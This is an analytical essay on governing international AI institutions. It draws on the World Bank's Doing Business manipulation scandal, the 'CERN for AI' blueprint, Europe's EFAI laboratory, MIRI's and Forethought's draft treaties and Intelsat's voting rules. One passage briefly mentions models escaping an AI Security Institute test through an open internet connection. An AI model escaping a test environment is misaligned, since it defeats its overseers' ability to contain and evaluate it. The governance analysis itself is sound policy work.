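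Founders of an international AI laboratory who distrust the largest powers could choose a host country that has no leading AI company, much as CERN's founders chose Switzerland. The host government would have less reason to interfere, but it would probably also know less about AI. Its security services might be unable to stop the spies that the laboratory would attract, so the members would have to lend it inspectors and security staff.

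A laboratory's council should not decide who reads an assessment of its own performance, wherever the laboratory is. The assessors could publish a summary on a date fixed before they start, after security staff have removed anything that would help a thief or a weapon-maker. Security staff could not remove a passage only because it was embarrassing, and the assessors would have the final say in any disagreement over whether a passage was a security risk or just embarrassing.

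## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking: pressure on published scores

ITER's Council tried to withhold an unflattering assessment of ITER. Managers at the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, altered assessments of the bank's member states before publishing them. An AI body that publishes test results would face similar pressure from the states that fund it.

### What a few places were worth

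Doing Business, which the World Bank published from 2003 to 2019, compared how easy governments made it to run a small or medium-sized company. The last edition ranked 190 economies. About 60 staff and consultants in the Bank's research department sent questionnaires to local specialists, such as lawyers and accountants. The specialists reported, for example, how many days it took to register a company and how many hours a firm spent on its taxes each year. The team turned about 490,000 data points into 41 indicators and then into one score per economy, according to the Bank's internal audit report, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020).

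Many countries in the middle of the table had almost equal scores, so in 2017 a difference of less than one point out of 100 changed China's rank by seven places. Ministers could present a rise as proof that their reforms had worked, and India's government publicly aimed for the top 50. Asia Times reports critics' complaints that countries pursued higher ranks through legal changes that had little real effect.

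From mid-2017 to April 2018, the Bank's leaders were also asking members for more capital, and they expected China to play a key role. Members eventually agreed to pay in $13 billion, and China's share of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm rose from about 4.5% to 5.7%.

### How China kept its place

The Bank's board hired the American law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

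China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and from May of that year its officials complained that the ranking ignored their reforms. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told them that the method might need updating but that reforms were the way to rise, which he said was his message to every government. In October the draft of the next edition ranked China 85th. China had improved, but the countries ranked near it had improved more. On 16 October the team approved the report for printing.

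The next day Kim's aides met the team's managers and asked what would happen if they added Hong Kong's data to China's. That would have put China 70th. On 18 October Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive under Kim, took over the matter and ruled out adding Hong Kong's data for political reasons. The managers then considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging them, but the same change would also have helped rival countries. The research department's senior director suggested publishing the real figures with an explanation.

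Instead, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking who was then advising Georgieva, worked with the team's managers to find individual entries that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and because the law was unique to China, giving it more credit changed no other country's score. Three such changes put China back in 78th place. The senior director accepted them, and told the lawyers that Georgieva had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

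Staff did not have to invent any figures, and they could defend the loan law change on its own, but they had searched only for changes that helped one country.

### The 2020 edition

By 2019, Djankov was running the research department's work on the ranking. A draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. He told the team to find a way to move Jordan down, and when a check confirmed Jordan's data, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One of the changes concerned a tax that the United Arab Emirates also had, so the team changed the Emirates' data too, which did not affect the country's rank.

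For Azerbaijan, Djankov had the team ignore three reforms it had already confirmed. This lowered the country's score by nearly two points and took it off the list. He also introduced a new scoring method weeks before publication, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The new method changed many other countries' scores too. The lawyers found no evidence that the president's office or the board was involved in the 2020 changes.

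Money may have played a part in the Saudi case. Saudi Arabia paid the Bank for advice on reforms, including advice on subjects the ranking covered. Djankov had predicted in a speech there that this advice would improve the country's results. Employees told the lawyers that the arrangement could look as if countries were paying for a better rank.

### What those named replied

Kim said that aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction to raise China's rank. The lawyers found no proof that he ordered improper changes, but thought his aides were probably trying to do what they believed he wanted. Djankov denied any role in the 2018 edition, and said he could not remember an email in which he praised the changes and approved publication. He defended his decisions on Azerbaijan, saying he suspected its government of influencing the people who answered the questionnaires.

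In a statement from the IMF (2021), Georgieva, who had moved to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as managing director in 2019, disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. She denied asking Djankov to get involved. She could not explain to the lawyers why she had collected a printed copy of the report from a manager's home the weekend before publication. China's foreign ministry called for a comprehensive investigation, according to ClickOnDetroit's *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (2021). The lawyers stressed that they were not accusing any government official of misconduct.

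The IMF's 24-member executive board then had to decide whether Georgieva could stay. It met eight times and heard from both her and the lawyers (MercoPress, *IMF Board reaffirms full confidence in Managing Director Georgieva Kristalina*, 2021). European governments wanted the matter settled quickly, while the United States and Japan, the largest shareholders, warned against endorsing her too soon (BusinessLIVE, *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary*, 2021). On 11 October 2021 the board declared full confidence in her, reasoning that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, 2021). She won a second term in 2024.

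Georgieva got a hearing, which José Bustani never had at the OPCW. But it is hard to prove anything "conclusively" when the meetings had no minutes and people's recollections conflict. The lawyers had chosen between the conflicting accounts, partly because emails and door records contradicted Djankov's. The governments on the IMF's board reached a more lenient conclusion, days after some of them had asked for the affair to end.

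### Six controls that did not stop it

| Control | How it should have worked | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer data review | Three colleagues in turn approve each set of data | The software let staff skip it, and the reviewers worked under the managers who wanted the changes |
| Bank-wide review | Other departments comment on the draft | Staff made the changes after it |
| Data lock | Nobody edits the data after the draft has gone out | Eleven users could lift it without an alert to management |
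| Written procedures | Staff can point to a rule and refuse | Important rules existed only as custom |
| Ethics office | Staff report pressure safely | Djankov told the team he had contacts there and would learn who complained |
| Internal audit | Auditors test the other controls | This audit began in 2020, after staff had come forward |

The auditors found that five of the nine improper changes had passed all three layers of review, so skipped reviews cannot explain all nine. For the 2018 edition, staff had skipped some part of the review for 801 of 2,170 sets of data. Reviewers who have received an order from the top will approve a change as readily as they make one. A missing record of the reason for a change was a better warning sign. Over three editions, staff made 112 changes after the Bank-wide review, and only the nine improper ones lacked a proper record of the reason.

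Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, gave an early warning in January 2018 when he publicly questioned Chile's ranking. He left the Bank that month. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he recalls being deeply concerned about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings. An outside review of the Chilean figures found no manipulation, and the altered Chinese entries stayed in place for two more years.

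The staff had good reasons to keep quiet. Some were on short contracts and could have lost the right to live in the United States if they lost their jobs. Others linked lost promotions to their refusal to manipulate data. Of 15 team members the auditors interviewed, nine reported pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had done it. General encouragement to use the ethics office had not led the eight to come forward. They did so in June 2020, after Djankov had left and an acting chief economist had written to the team asking directly about pressure.

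### What replaced the ranking

The Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, a day after the lawyers reported. The lawyers had recommended ways to fix the ranking, including regular outside audits and not sharing the ranks outside the team until they were final. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group had just finished a draft evaluation of the ranking and turned its own recommendations into general lessons, according to its report *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

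Business Ready, the successor to Doing Business, first appeared in 2024. The World Bank publishes the detailed data and tools that outsiders need to recalculate the results. It has written down the procedures, records who changes data, and has placed ethics staff in the team. For questions put to specialists, the score is normally based on the median answer from three to five of them, so one unusual answer has little effect. Governments may fill in the questionnaires, but the team uses their answers only to check the other answers.

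Business Ready also has no overall score. It groups countries into fifths on each of ten topics and three broader measures, but newspapers rebuilt the ranking by averaging the three measures. In Senegal, Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires* put Morocco second in Africa with 63.44 points and Mauritius third with 63.20, so a government can still care about a quarter of a point.

The project's separation from senior management is weaker than the rest. The World Bank's handbook places the project in the same research department, under the chief economist, so its protection from managers higher up depends on written rules.

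A sister project that compares cities and regions within a country has kept more of the old conflict of interest. Under the World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025), governments can request a study, help choose its subjects and pay for it through an advisory contract. They may see the report two weeks early, and the Bank's office for that country gives one of the final clearances. Country offices know local conditions, but in 2017 the Bank's country director for China joined discussions in Georgieva's office about how to raise China's rank. The subnational project and the main B-READY project can also share staff and use each other's data for checking.

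There is little evidence yet on whether the new safeguards work. San Martin and Huryol (2025), in *B-READY 2025*, reran the calculations on another computer and reproduced every table and chart. They did so for the Bank, and the published files leave out some restricted data (World Bank's *Reproducibility package for Business Ready 2025 Report* (2025)). More importantly, the 2018 edition could have passed the same check, because staff had changed the data used to rank China 78th and the calculations themselves may have been correct. Published answers and a log of changes offer more protection against such changes, provided that outsiders can see both.

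The project has also had little time to attract serious pressure. Its 2025 edition covered 101 economies but not India, one of the Bank's largest borrowers. Mint's *Ease of doing business* (2026) gave September 2026 as the expected date for India's first scores, but on 29 November the World Bank's page still showed the 2025 edition as the latest.

### Certifying a funder's model

Suppose an international AI body gets 40% of its budget from two countries with leading AI companies. It asks each new model 100 questions about making dangerous viruses and certifies the model if no more than 20 answers would help an amateur. A model from one of the two countries gives 22 helpful answers, and its government is about to decide on next year's contribution. A manager who wants to avoid trouble could ask for a second review of a few borderline answers. If graders reclassify three as unhelpful, the model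 passes with 19.

The difference between 19 and 22 means very little. If the questions are a random sample of those an amateur might ask, the margin of error around 22% is about 8 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08

With 1,000 questions the margin would fall to about 2.6 points, and three reclassified answers would move the score by only 0.3 points. A longer test is expensive because experts must grade the answers, but it makes small favours much less useful. The body could also publish the score with its margin and leave the pass mark to national regulators, as Business Ready leaves out an overall rank. Countries without an expert regulator would still want a plain verdict, so some organisation would probably have to give one.

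Whenever graders reconsider answers that count against a model, they should also reconsider an equal number of borderline answers that went in its favour. These should be mixed with answers from other models, and the graders should not know which model wrote which. Changes to the scoring method should wait for the next round of tests unless the body finds a real mistake in the method. In that case, it should correct every model's score and publish the old scores beside the new ones.

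The executive head and the board should learn a score only after the testers have locked it and sent a copy to the external auditor. The developer and its government could then object in writing within, say, ten days, and the body would publish the objections without any hazardous detail. Leaders sometimes spot real errors, and they could raise them through the same written procedure but not correct them quietly. If a test reveals an immediate danger, the testers can lock the result and warn the head within the hour.

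Members should fix their contributions for several years at a time, so that the body issues fewer verdicts during funding negotiations. New models come out too often to avoid every overlap, so the body should also log each contact between its staff and a member government about a pending result, and publish the log with the verdict. The Chinese officials who lobbied Kim broke no rule that the lawyers identified, and a ban on such conversations would only lead people to hold them in private. The body should not sell developers advice on passing its tests, even if the income would be useful.

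Testers need to be able to refuse pressure to change a result. Their manager should not decide alone whether to renew their contracts, and the host country should let them stay for some months after a dismissal. Complaints about pressure should go to the outside experts on the audit committee, who would also ask every tester, after each disputed verdict, whether anyone had sought a different result. Each year, a testing institute from a country without a leading AI company should regrade a random sample of the models' original answers, under the body's security rules. Recalculating scores from the body's own grades would not reveal the kind of change that kept China in 78th place.

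## The "CERN for AI" blueprint: three boards and a safety framework

Unlike a testing body, which has no model to sell, a laboratory that builds AI would have to judge its own product while its member governments hoped for income and prestige from it. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes such a laboratory. The European-led institution would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The name comes from the physics laboratory near Geneva, but the legal form and governing boards are different.

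No government has adopted the design, but seven European countries launched a much smaller laboratory in December 2026. They have not yet settled most of its rules.

### The boards and the directors

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board: one political representative per country, perhaps one from the European Commission | Each government, subject to approval by supermajority | Appoints and can replace the executive director; approves major decisions |
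| Mission Alignment Board: independent experts | The governments choose the first members, who then propose their own successors for approval | Audits strategic matters and publishes parts of the results |
| Scaling and Deployment Board: outside experts | The governments, in staggered terms | Advises on training larger models and on releasing them |
| Five directors: executive, research, infrastructure, security, operations | The governments choose the executive director, who chooses the rest | Make all internal decisions |
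| Programme panels: experts for each research programme | The director of research | Recommend whether to approve a programme, then evaluate it |

The executive director could overrule the other four directors and dismiss them. Managers would report to the governments every quarter, and the governments would stay out of daily work.

A country's votes would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The authors left the threshold to negotiators, which is a lot to leave. Suppose ten countries share half the votes equally and the other half in proportion to their payments, and one of them pays 40% of the total:

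vote share = ½ × 10% + ½ × 40% = 25%

That country could block a decision that needs four-fifths of the votes, but not one that needs two-thirds. The Commission's representative would only break ties, so they could not help a decision reach a supermajority.

The governments could also discipline each other. A member that passed on technology without permission, or deliberately obstructed the laboratory, could lose its vote, its access to sensitive work and finally its membership.

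### Why politicians, and why so few managers

Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the politics should be open, because AI is already a geopolitical matter and a board of neutral-looking scientists would invite governments to apply pressure covertly. Companies would advise but not govern, so that private interests could not capture a public institution. Politicians would decide only on strategy, because otherwise they might steer money towards their own industries.

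Some scientists want a seat as well. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, say CERN succeeded partly because each country has both a scientific and a political delegate. The Centre for Future Generations has since moved closer to this view. In *Frontier AI initiative*, its response to a later Franco-German plan, the think tank called for a board with the right mix of technical and political members. A scientific delegate would still represent a country, but could tell whether a test result was convincing.

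The light hierarchy comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Such agencies give talented programme directors money, a deadline and wide discretion. The blueprint blames added bureaucracy for ARPA's weaker performance in later years. It also criticises many public bodies for auditing small expenses in detail while nobody has to explain the big decisions. The UNOPS loans, on which no government voted, are an example.

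In AI, though, a small decision can be dangerous. No board of governments would have discussed the open internet connection that helped models escape the AI Security Institute's test. Under the blueprint, the Mission Alignment Board would not audit daily processes either. Apart from the managers, only the Scaling and Deployment Board would watch such small decisions.

### Rules that tighten as models improve

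The blueprint's Safety and Security Framework would define levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level requires. If a model exceeded a set level of capability in synthetic biology, for example, the laboratory might have to monitor its use more closely and protect its weights better. The managers and the Scaling and Deployment Board would write the framework, drawing on those of AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the governments would approve it.

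The Responsible Governance Plan would apply the same idea to the institution itself. The Mission Alignment Board would draft a list of triggers and the change each would require, such as an extra approval before a very large release or security clearances for staff. According to the blueprint, such changes would otherwise have to happen under tremendous pressure. Agreeing on them early also avoids burdening a young laboratory with checks it does not need yet.

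The plan depends on somebody declaring that a trigger has been reached, and if the managers run the tests, they control the evidence. More centralisation and wider use of security clearances would protect a dangerous model from thieves, but they could also reduce scrutiny, because fewer people could see what the managers were doing.

The blueprint is also inconsistent about who approves the plan. One passage requires the consent of both the governments and the executive director, while another mentions only the governments. The second version is better, because the first would let executive directors veto new checks on themselves.

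### One model on its way to release

Suppose the laboratory wants a model that finds and repairs security flaws in software. The programme director spends three months refining the plan with a panel of experts. The directors then put the programme in the upper security tier, because a model that can repair flaws can also exploit them. An in-house team builds the model.

In testing, the finished model breaks into eight of ten practice networks without help. Under the framework, this makes the model too dangerous for the laboratory to publish its weights. The laboratory could still license the weights to vetted companies in return for funding, or keep them and sell access through its own servers. The director of research prefers licences, while the director of security wants the laboratory to keep the weights. The executive director agrees with the director of research, and could replace the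 director of security if the objections continued.

The Scaling and Deployment Board then advises the managers and the governments. If it opposes the licences, the governments could still approve them by supermajority, since its advice appears to bind nobody. They have reasons to do so, because licence income could reduce what they pay and their own companies would be among the buyers. The Mission Alignment Board has no vote. It can audit the decision and publish part of what it finds, but the companies may already have the weights by then.

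Even this much scrutiny applies only if someone calls the release "significant", because the governments approve only significant decisions and the blueprint does not define the term. An executive director who described the model as an update of an earlier one might need to mention it only in the next quarterly report. A fixed list would be safer, with a vote required for any model above a set capability level and any transfer of weights out of the laboratory. If the expert board objected, the release would wait until the governments had answered the objection in writing.

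### Auditing one's own rules

The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the Safety and Security Framework, share responsibility with the director of security for daily compliance, and audit how the laboratory applies the framework. The three lines model gives these jobs to different people.

An audit can check whether staff followed a rule and whether the rule is any good, but the people who wrote the rule are poorly placed to judge its quality. Suppose the board's experts chose the ten practice networks and decided that six break-ins make a model dangerous. A year later, a new model manages only four, because the networks are old and it is best at attacking modern ones. Staff ran the test correctly, so auditors checking compliance would find nothing wrong. To find and report the fault, the experts would have to doubt their own choice of networks and tell the governments they had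 chosen badly. The experts also share responsibility for daily compliance, so every breach they report is partly their own failure.

Auditors elsewhere have rules against reviewing their own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that an auditor is not objective about work she was responsible for in the previous year. EU law bars the external auditor of a bank or listed company from designing that client's financial controls.

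This arrangement has some merit. Experts who know why a rule exists will notice sooner when someone obeys its wording but defeats its purpose, and few people know enough about both AI and security to do either job. The experts would also be independent of the executive director, so managers would not simply be auditing themselves.

The two expert boards could solve most of the problem by auditing each other. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the safety framework, which it did not write, and the Scaling and Deployment Board would audit the governance plan. The Mission Alignment Board would need its own technical staff and budget, because its members might be better judges of strategy than of computer security.

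Someone else would then need to oversee daily compliance, and the blueprint names no chief risk officer. The director of security comes closest, but preventing theft is a different job from asking whether the laboratory should train a model at all. The blueprint leaves room for more directors and suggests one for products. A chief risk officer whom only the governments could dismiss would fit the same structure without adding a layer of management.

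Members of the Mission Alignment Board propose their own successors. This makes the board hard for a government to pack, and the executive director, unlike the head of UNOPS, has no say in who joins. But people tend to propose colleagues who think as they do, so after ten years the board could consist of the founders' friends. To reduce this risk, science academies could nominate two candidates for every second vacancy, and the governments would choose between them.

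Nobody would formally oversee the board of government representatives. The blueprint says only that the board should serve the citizens of all member countries. Each representative would be accountable only in their own country.

### What EU law would add

The proposed legal form would supply some of the missing oversight. The blueprint recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between public and private members, on the advice of The Good Lobby, which compared six existing models. A Joint Undertaking can take money from the EU, governments and companies, pay competitive salaries and admit countries outside the EU. It is also quicker to create than a treaty organisation. The blueprint cites EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, as operational ten months after the Commission proposed it. That figure is generous, because the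 Commission managed EuroHPC until September 2020, more than two and a half years after the proposal.

The European Court of Auditors examines every Joint Undertaking's accounts and payments each year, so it would see far more of the laboratory than it does of the European Investment Bank. The Commission's internal auditor also has access, the European Parliament votes each year on whether to sign off the budget, and the EU's fraud investigators can open cases. The auditors also report problems beyond accounting errors. In their report on 2023, they noted that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. A laboratory with too few people to run its safety tests could expect similar criticism. But the auditors would not know whether the ten practice networks were well chosen.

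The EU's courts could annul the laboratory's decisions and award damages for harm its staff caused. That is more than the villagers in Gujarat could get from the International Finance Corporation. But an outsider who wants a decision annulled must normally show that it concerns her directly and individually, which few people could show about the release of a model. ClientEarth could challenge the European Investment Bank because an EU law lets environmental groups request a review, but there is no such law for AI.

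The EU's AI Act comes closest to checking the models themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and require its withdrawal from the market. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

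This would partly close the gap left by the self-auditing board, because the AI Office did not write the laboratory's framework. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, when the laboratory would run its most hazardous experiments, and it does not apply to purely military systems.

The Commission would also have a conflict of interest. It would help fund the laboratory, employ its internal auditor and regulate its models, and it might hold a seat on the laboratory's board. An official who ordered one of those models withdrawn would embarrass her own institution. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the law that created the laboratory could require it to do so in every case and to publish their conclusions.

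None of this would change who inside the organization can stop a release. The executive director could still dismiss the director of security, and the expert board's advice would still be non-binding. EU auditors and judges would mostly act after a release.

### The laboratory Europe is setting up instead

The Centre for Future Generations think tank first looked to RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* proposed that RAISE host the research arm, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking. Hoos and Irgens dismiss the Commission's AI for Science plans as largely a bundle of research grants and say the Commission has established nothing resembling a CERN for AI.

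Governments then took a different route. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission, according to the French presidency's statement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI seems to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission that Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, expected to start in March.

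EFAI's first phase should bring together just over €1 billion in money, computing time and engineering help, about a thirtieth of what the blueprint calls for. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD, have promised €800 million of that over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The governments are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. The laboratory will study models of the physical world and new learning methods. A project this small does not need everything in the blueprint, but it could adopt the idea of triggers.

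The laboratory will be a non-profit European company, not a Joint Undertaking. Its owner will be a public consortium that the governments plan to set up to pool their computing power. Such companies register in one member state and follow much of its company law, so the laboratory should have no immunity, and the AI Office could fine it like any other developer. But public audit would be weaker, because the European Court of Auditors would audit the use of EU money and not the whole company.

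An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the laboratory's management, its first research topics and the rules for sharing public computing time. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. The founders want both open science and spin-off companies. Libnanews reports that the launch statement does not set terms for publishing the laboratory's models and their weights. If the founders leave those terms to the management, the laboratory could publish a model's weights without asking anyone outside it. The consortium could prevent that now by giving itself, in the company's statutes, the right to refuse publication of models at or above a stated capability level.

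## Two draft treaties for advanced AI: vetoes and weighted votes

The governments behind Europe's new laboratory have yet to decide who may refuse to publish a model, but two research groups have already drafted voting rules for bodies that would be far more powerful. One body would stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every kind of thinking, while the other would build it. Both groups carefully specified which countries decide about AI, but neither wrote a rule on who checks the organisation itself, so that depends on who can win or block a vote.

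### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The stricter draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some strong open models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission.

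To make these limits verifiable, states would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone who kept that many at home would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. States would also ban research that makes training much more efficient.

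An Executive Council would act as the board, starting with the United States and China as its only members, though it could admit others. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and appoint the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, which is the secretariat. These decisions would need consensus, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would accept the same limits but have no vote, though the Council could invite some of them to its debates. Scher and colleagues write that the Council emulates the IAEA's Board, but that Board has 35 members and none of them has a veto.

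The Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council could recall them earlier. The Director-General could create and disband technical divisions, and could change some rules alone in an emergency. For example, if a researcher published a method that trains the same model with a third of the computing power, the Director-General could lower the limit on computing power that day, but the cut would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The text does not prohibit a Director-General from issuing the same cut again on day 31, and the negotiators would need to settle whether to allow this.

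### Each side checks for itself

None of the draft's 15 articles creates an audit committee, a risk committee, an internal audit office or an external auditor. The technical body would have divisions for finance and for legal compliance, but both would answer to the Director-General. The "embedded auditors" in Article IX would work inside AI organisations and look for banned research. Article X protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the treaty, so it would probably protect an employee of the technical body who reported a colleague for hiding a breach. It does not clearly cover reports of a careless leak or a rigged contract. At a conference every three years, all members could discuss how the treaty was working, but only the Council could amend it.

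Scher and colleagues may not oppose audits, since they offer the text as an illustration and leave much of the detail to annexes. They also have less reason to care about audits, because they expect the United States and China to insist on verifying compliance through their own analysis, using their own intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned about compliance, unfiltered. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve each permitted run above the lower limit in writing, on site, before it began. The American and Soviet missile treaties similarly left verification mainly to the two parties.

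Having rival states check the evidence is a strong protection against a false verdict. If a Director-General cleared a Chinese data centre under pressure from Beijing, American analysts would have the same files and good reason to look for the error. When World Bank staff altered China's score, no rival was checking the data.

The arrangement is much weaker against leaks, because sending complete files to two intelligence services creates more copies that could leak. It also does little to protect other countries. Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a large medical model. It must show the technical body its training code, and the body shares information about the run with Washington and Beijing. If the company's methods later turned up at an American or Chinese competitor, Brazil would have no vote in the Council that investigates, and the competitor's government could block the investigation.

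### What a veto protects

A veto favours whatever happens when nobody reaches a decision. For training runs, that is the cautious outcome, because a run cannot start if either inspector refuses to sign. The veto has the opposite effect on inspections of suspected sites, which the Council must approve by consensus. China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one at home. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it.

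If one power blocked an inspection, the other could still treat that as a warning and act on it. Article XII allows a state with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence to sabotage the site or, as a last resort, to bomb it. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it could find against the attacker only by consensus, so neither of its two founding members could be censured without its own consent.

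Simple arithmetic explains why the authors want a small Council. Suppose each member blocks a given proposal with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Then, for a council of n members:

chance that the proposal passes = 0.9ⁿ

Two members would pass a proposed change 81% of the time, five would pass it 59% of the time, and ten would pass it 35% of the time. Each new member with a veto makes it harder to change anything, even to tighten a limit that has become dangerously loose.

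The same calculation overestimates how likely the Council is to act on matters within its own organisation, because members will not block at random. For example, a member might have a 0.8 probability of blocking an audit of inspectors it had sent. The chance of an audit would then fall to 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%.

A Director-General who created a risk division under a chief risk officer could later disband it, although either Council member could probably veto that. Neither member could dismiss the officer directly, but each could put pressure on the Director-General, who needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing for the budget and for a second four-year term.

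Recall also requires consensus, which gives the Director-General some protection. The United States led the removal of José Bustani from the OPCW, but under this draft it could not remove a Director-General whom China wanted to keep. The same rule would protect a corrupt Director-General who had one powerful ally.

### A treaty to build AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the Oxford research group Forethought, describes an organisation with the opposite purpose. It would pay one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, and would eventually build superintelligence. Members would need the organisation's approval for their own largest training runs. The author offers the design tentatively and has since become more hesitant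 about it.

There would be nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. Votes would follow equity, as in a company:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
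| All countries in good standing, whether or not they join | 10% | Unclear for countries that do not join |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |

Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. Few countries could earn a seat through the reserved tenth, since an average country's share of it would be about 0.05% of the total investment.

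Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include which company to hire, what values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and amendments to the treaty. For these the United States would have to find more support:

66.7 − 52 = 14.7 points

The eight other founders would have 15 points between them, so the United States and all eight could narrowly pass a major decision without anyone else. Holders other than the United States would need more than 33.3 of their combined 48 points, or about 70%, to block one.

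The 52% understates American power, because companies could buy equity but not votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points that carry votes:

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

It could then also make major decisions alone. The same would be true before anyone had bought any of the 23%, unless unsold equity counted in the total. The drafters could prevent this by always requiring 66.7 of the full 100 points.

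Forethought's summary includes further safeguards that are missing from the draft treaty text. At least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to any major decision. If technically feasible, the organisation would split the encrypted weights among the founders, and two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

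The summary leaves it unclear whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, each of the nine leaders could veto the whole project. If each had an independent 5% chance of using their switch in a crisis, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would do so. Requiring several countries to act together would be more stable.

### How Intelsat's own board worked

Forethought took the idea from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat under interim agreements in 1964. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. Votes were based on each member's expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% of the vote at the start. New members could hold no more than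 17% in total, which kept the American share above 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American votes plus 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including the budget and contracts, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

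In the AGI design, as in Intelsat, the United States needs slightly less than a third of everyone else's votes for an important decision. But allies had a say over Intelsat's budget, while the AGI project's list of major decisions doesn't include budgets.

The United States had accepted that its allies would renegotiate the terms, and it lost its majority in 1973. JAXA's *Article IX*, the voting rules as published by Japan's space agency, shows what replaced it. The board had about 20 governors. None could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the governors could not agree unanimously, a substantive proposal could pass in either of two ways:

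- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it;
- all the governors except three supported it, whatever their share of the votes.

A governor with 40% of the votes could stop a proposal from passing by the two-thirds route, but the proposal would still pass if 17 of the 20 governors supported it. The largest member therefore needed three allies to block a proposal completely. This is a better model for an AI body than the 1964 rules because it gives the largest contributor influence that reflects its size without letting it defeat everybody else.

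Intelsat also faced misconduct by its own head. In November 1986 its auditors, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., questioned payments for its new headquarters in Washington. Intelsat put the Director General, Richard Colino, and one of his deputies, José Alegrett, on leave and named an acting head, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Intelsat dismissed both men the next month. They had rigged building contracts in return for kickbacks, and about $5 million was misspent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Second Ex-Intelsat Official Admits Fraud*. American prosecutors charged Colino, an American, over the scheme, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

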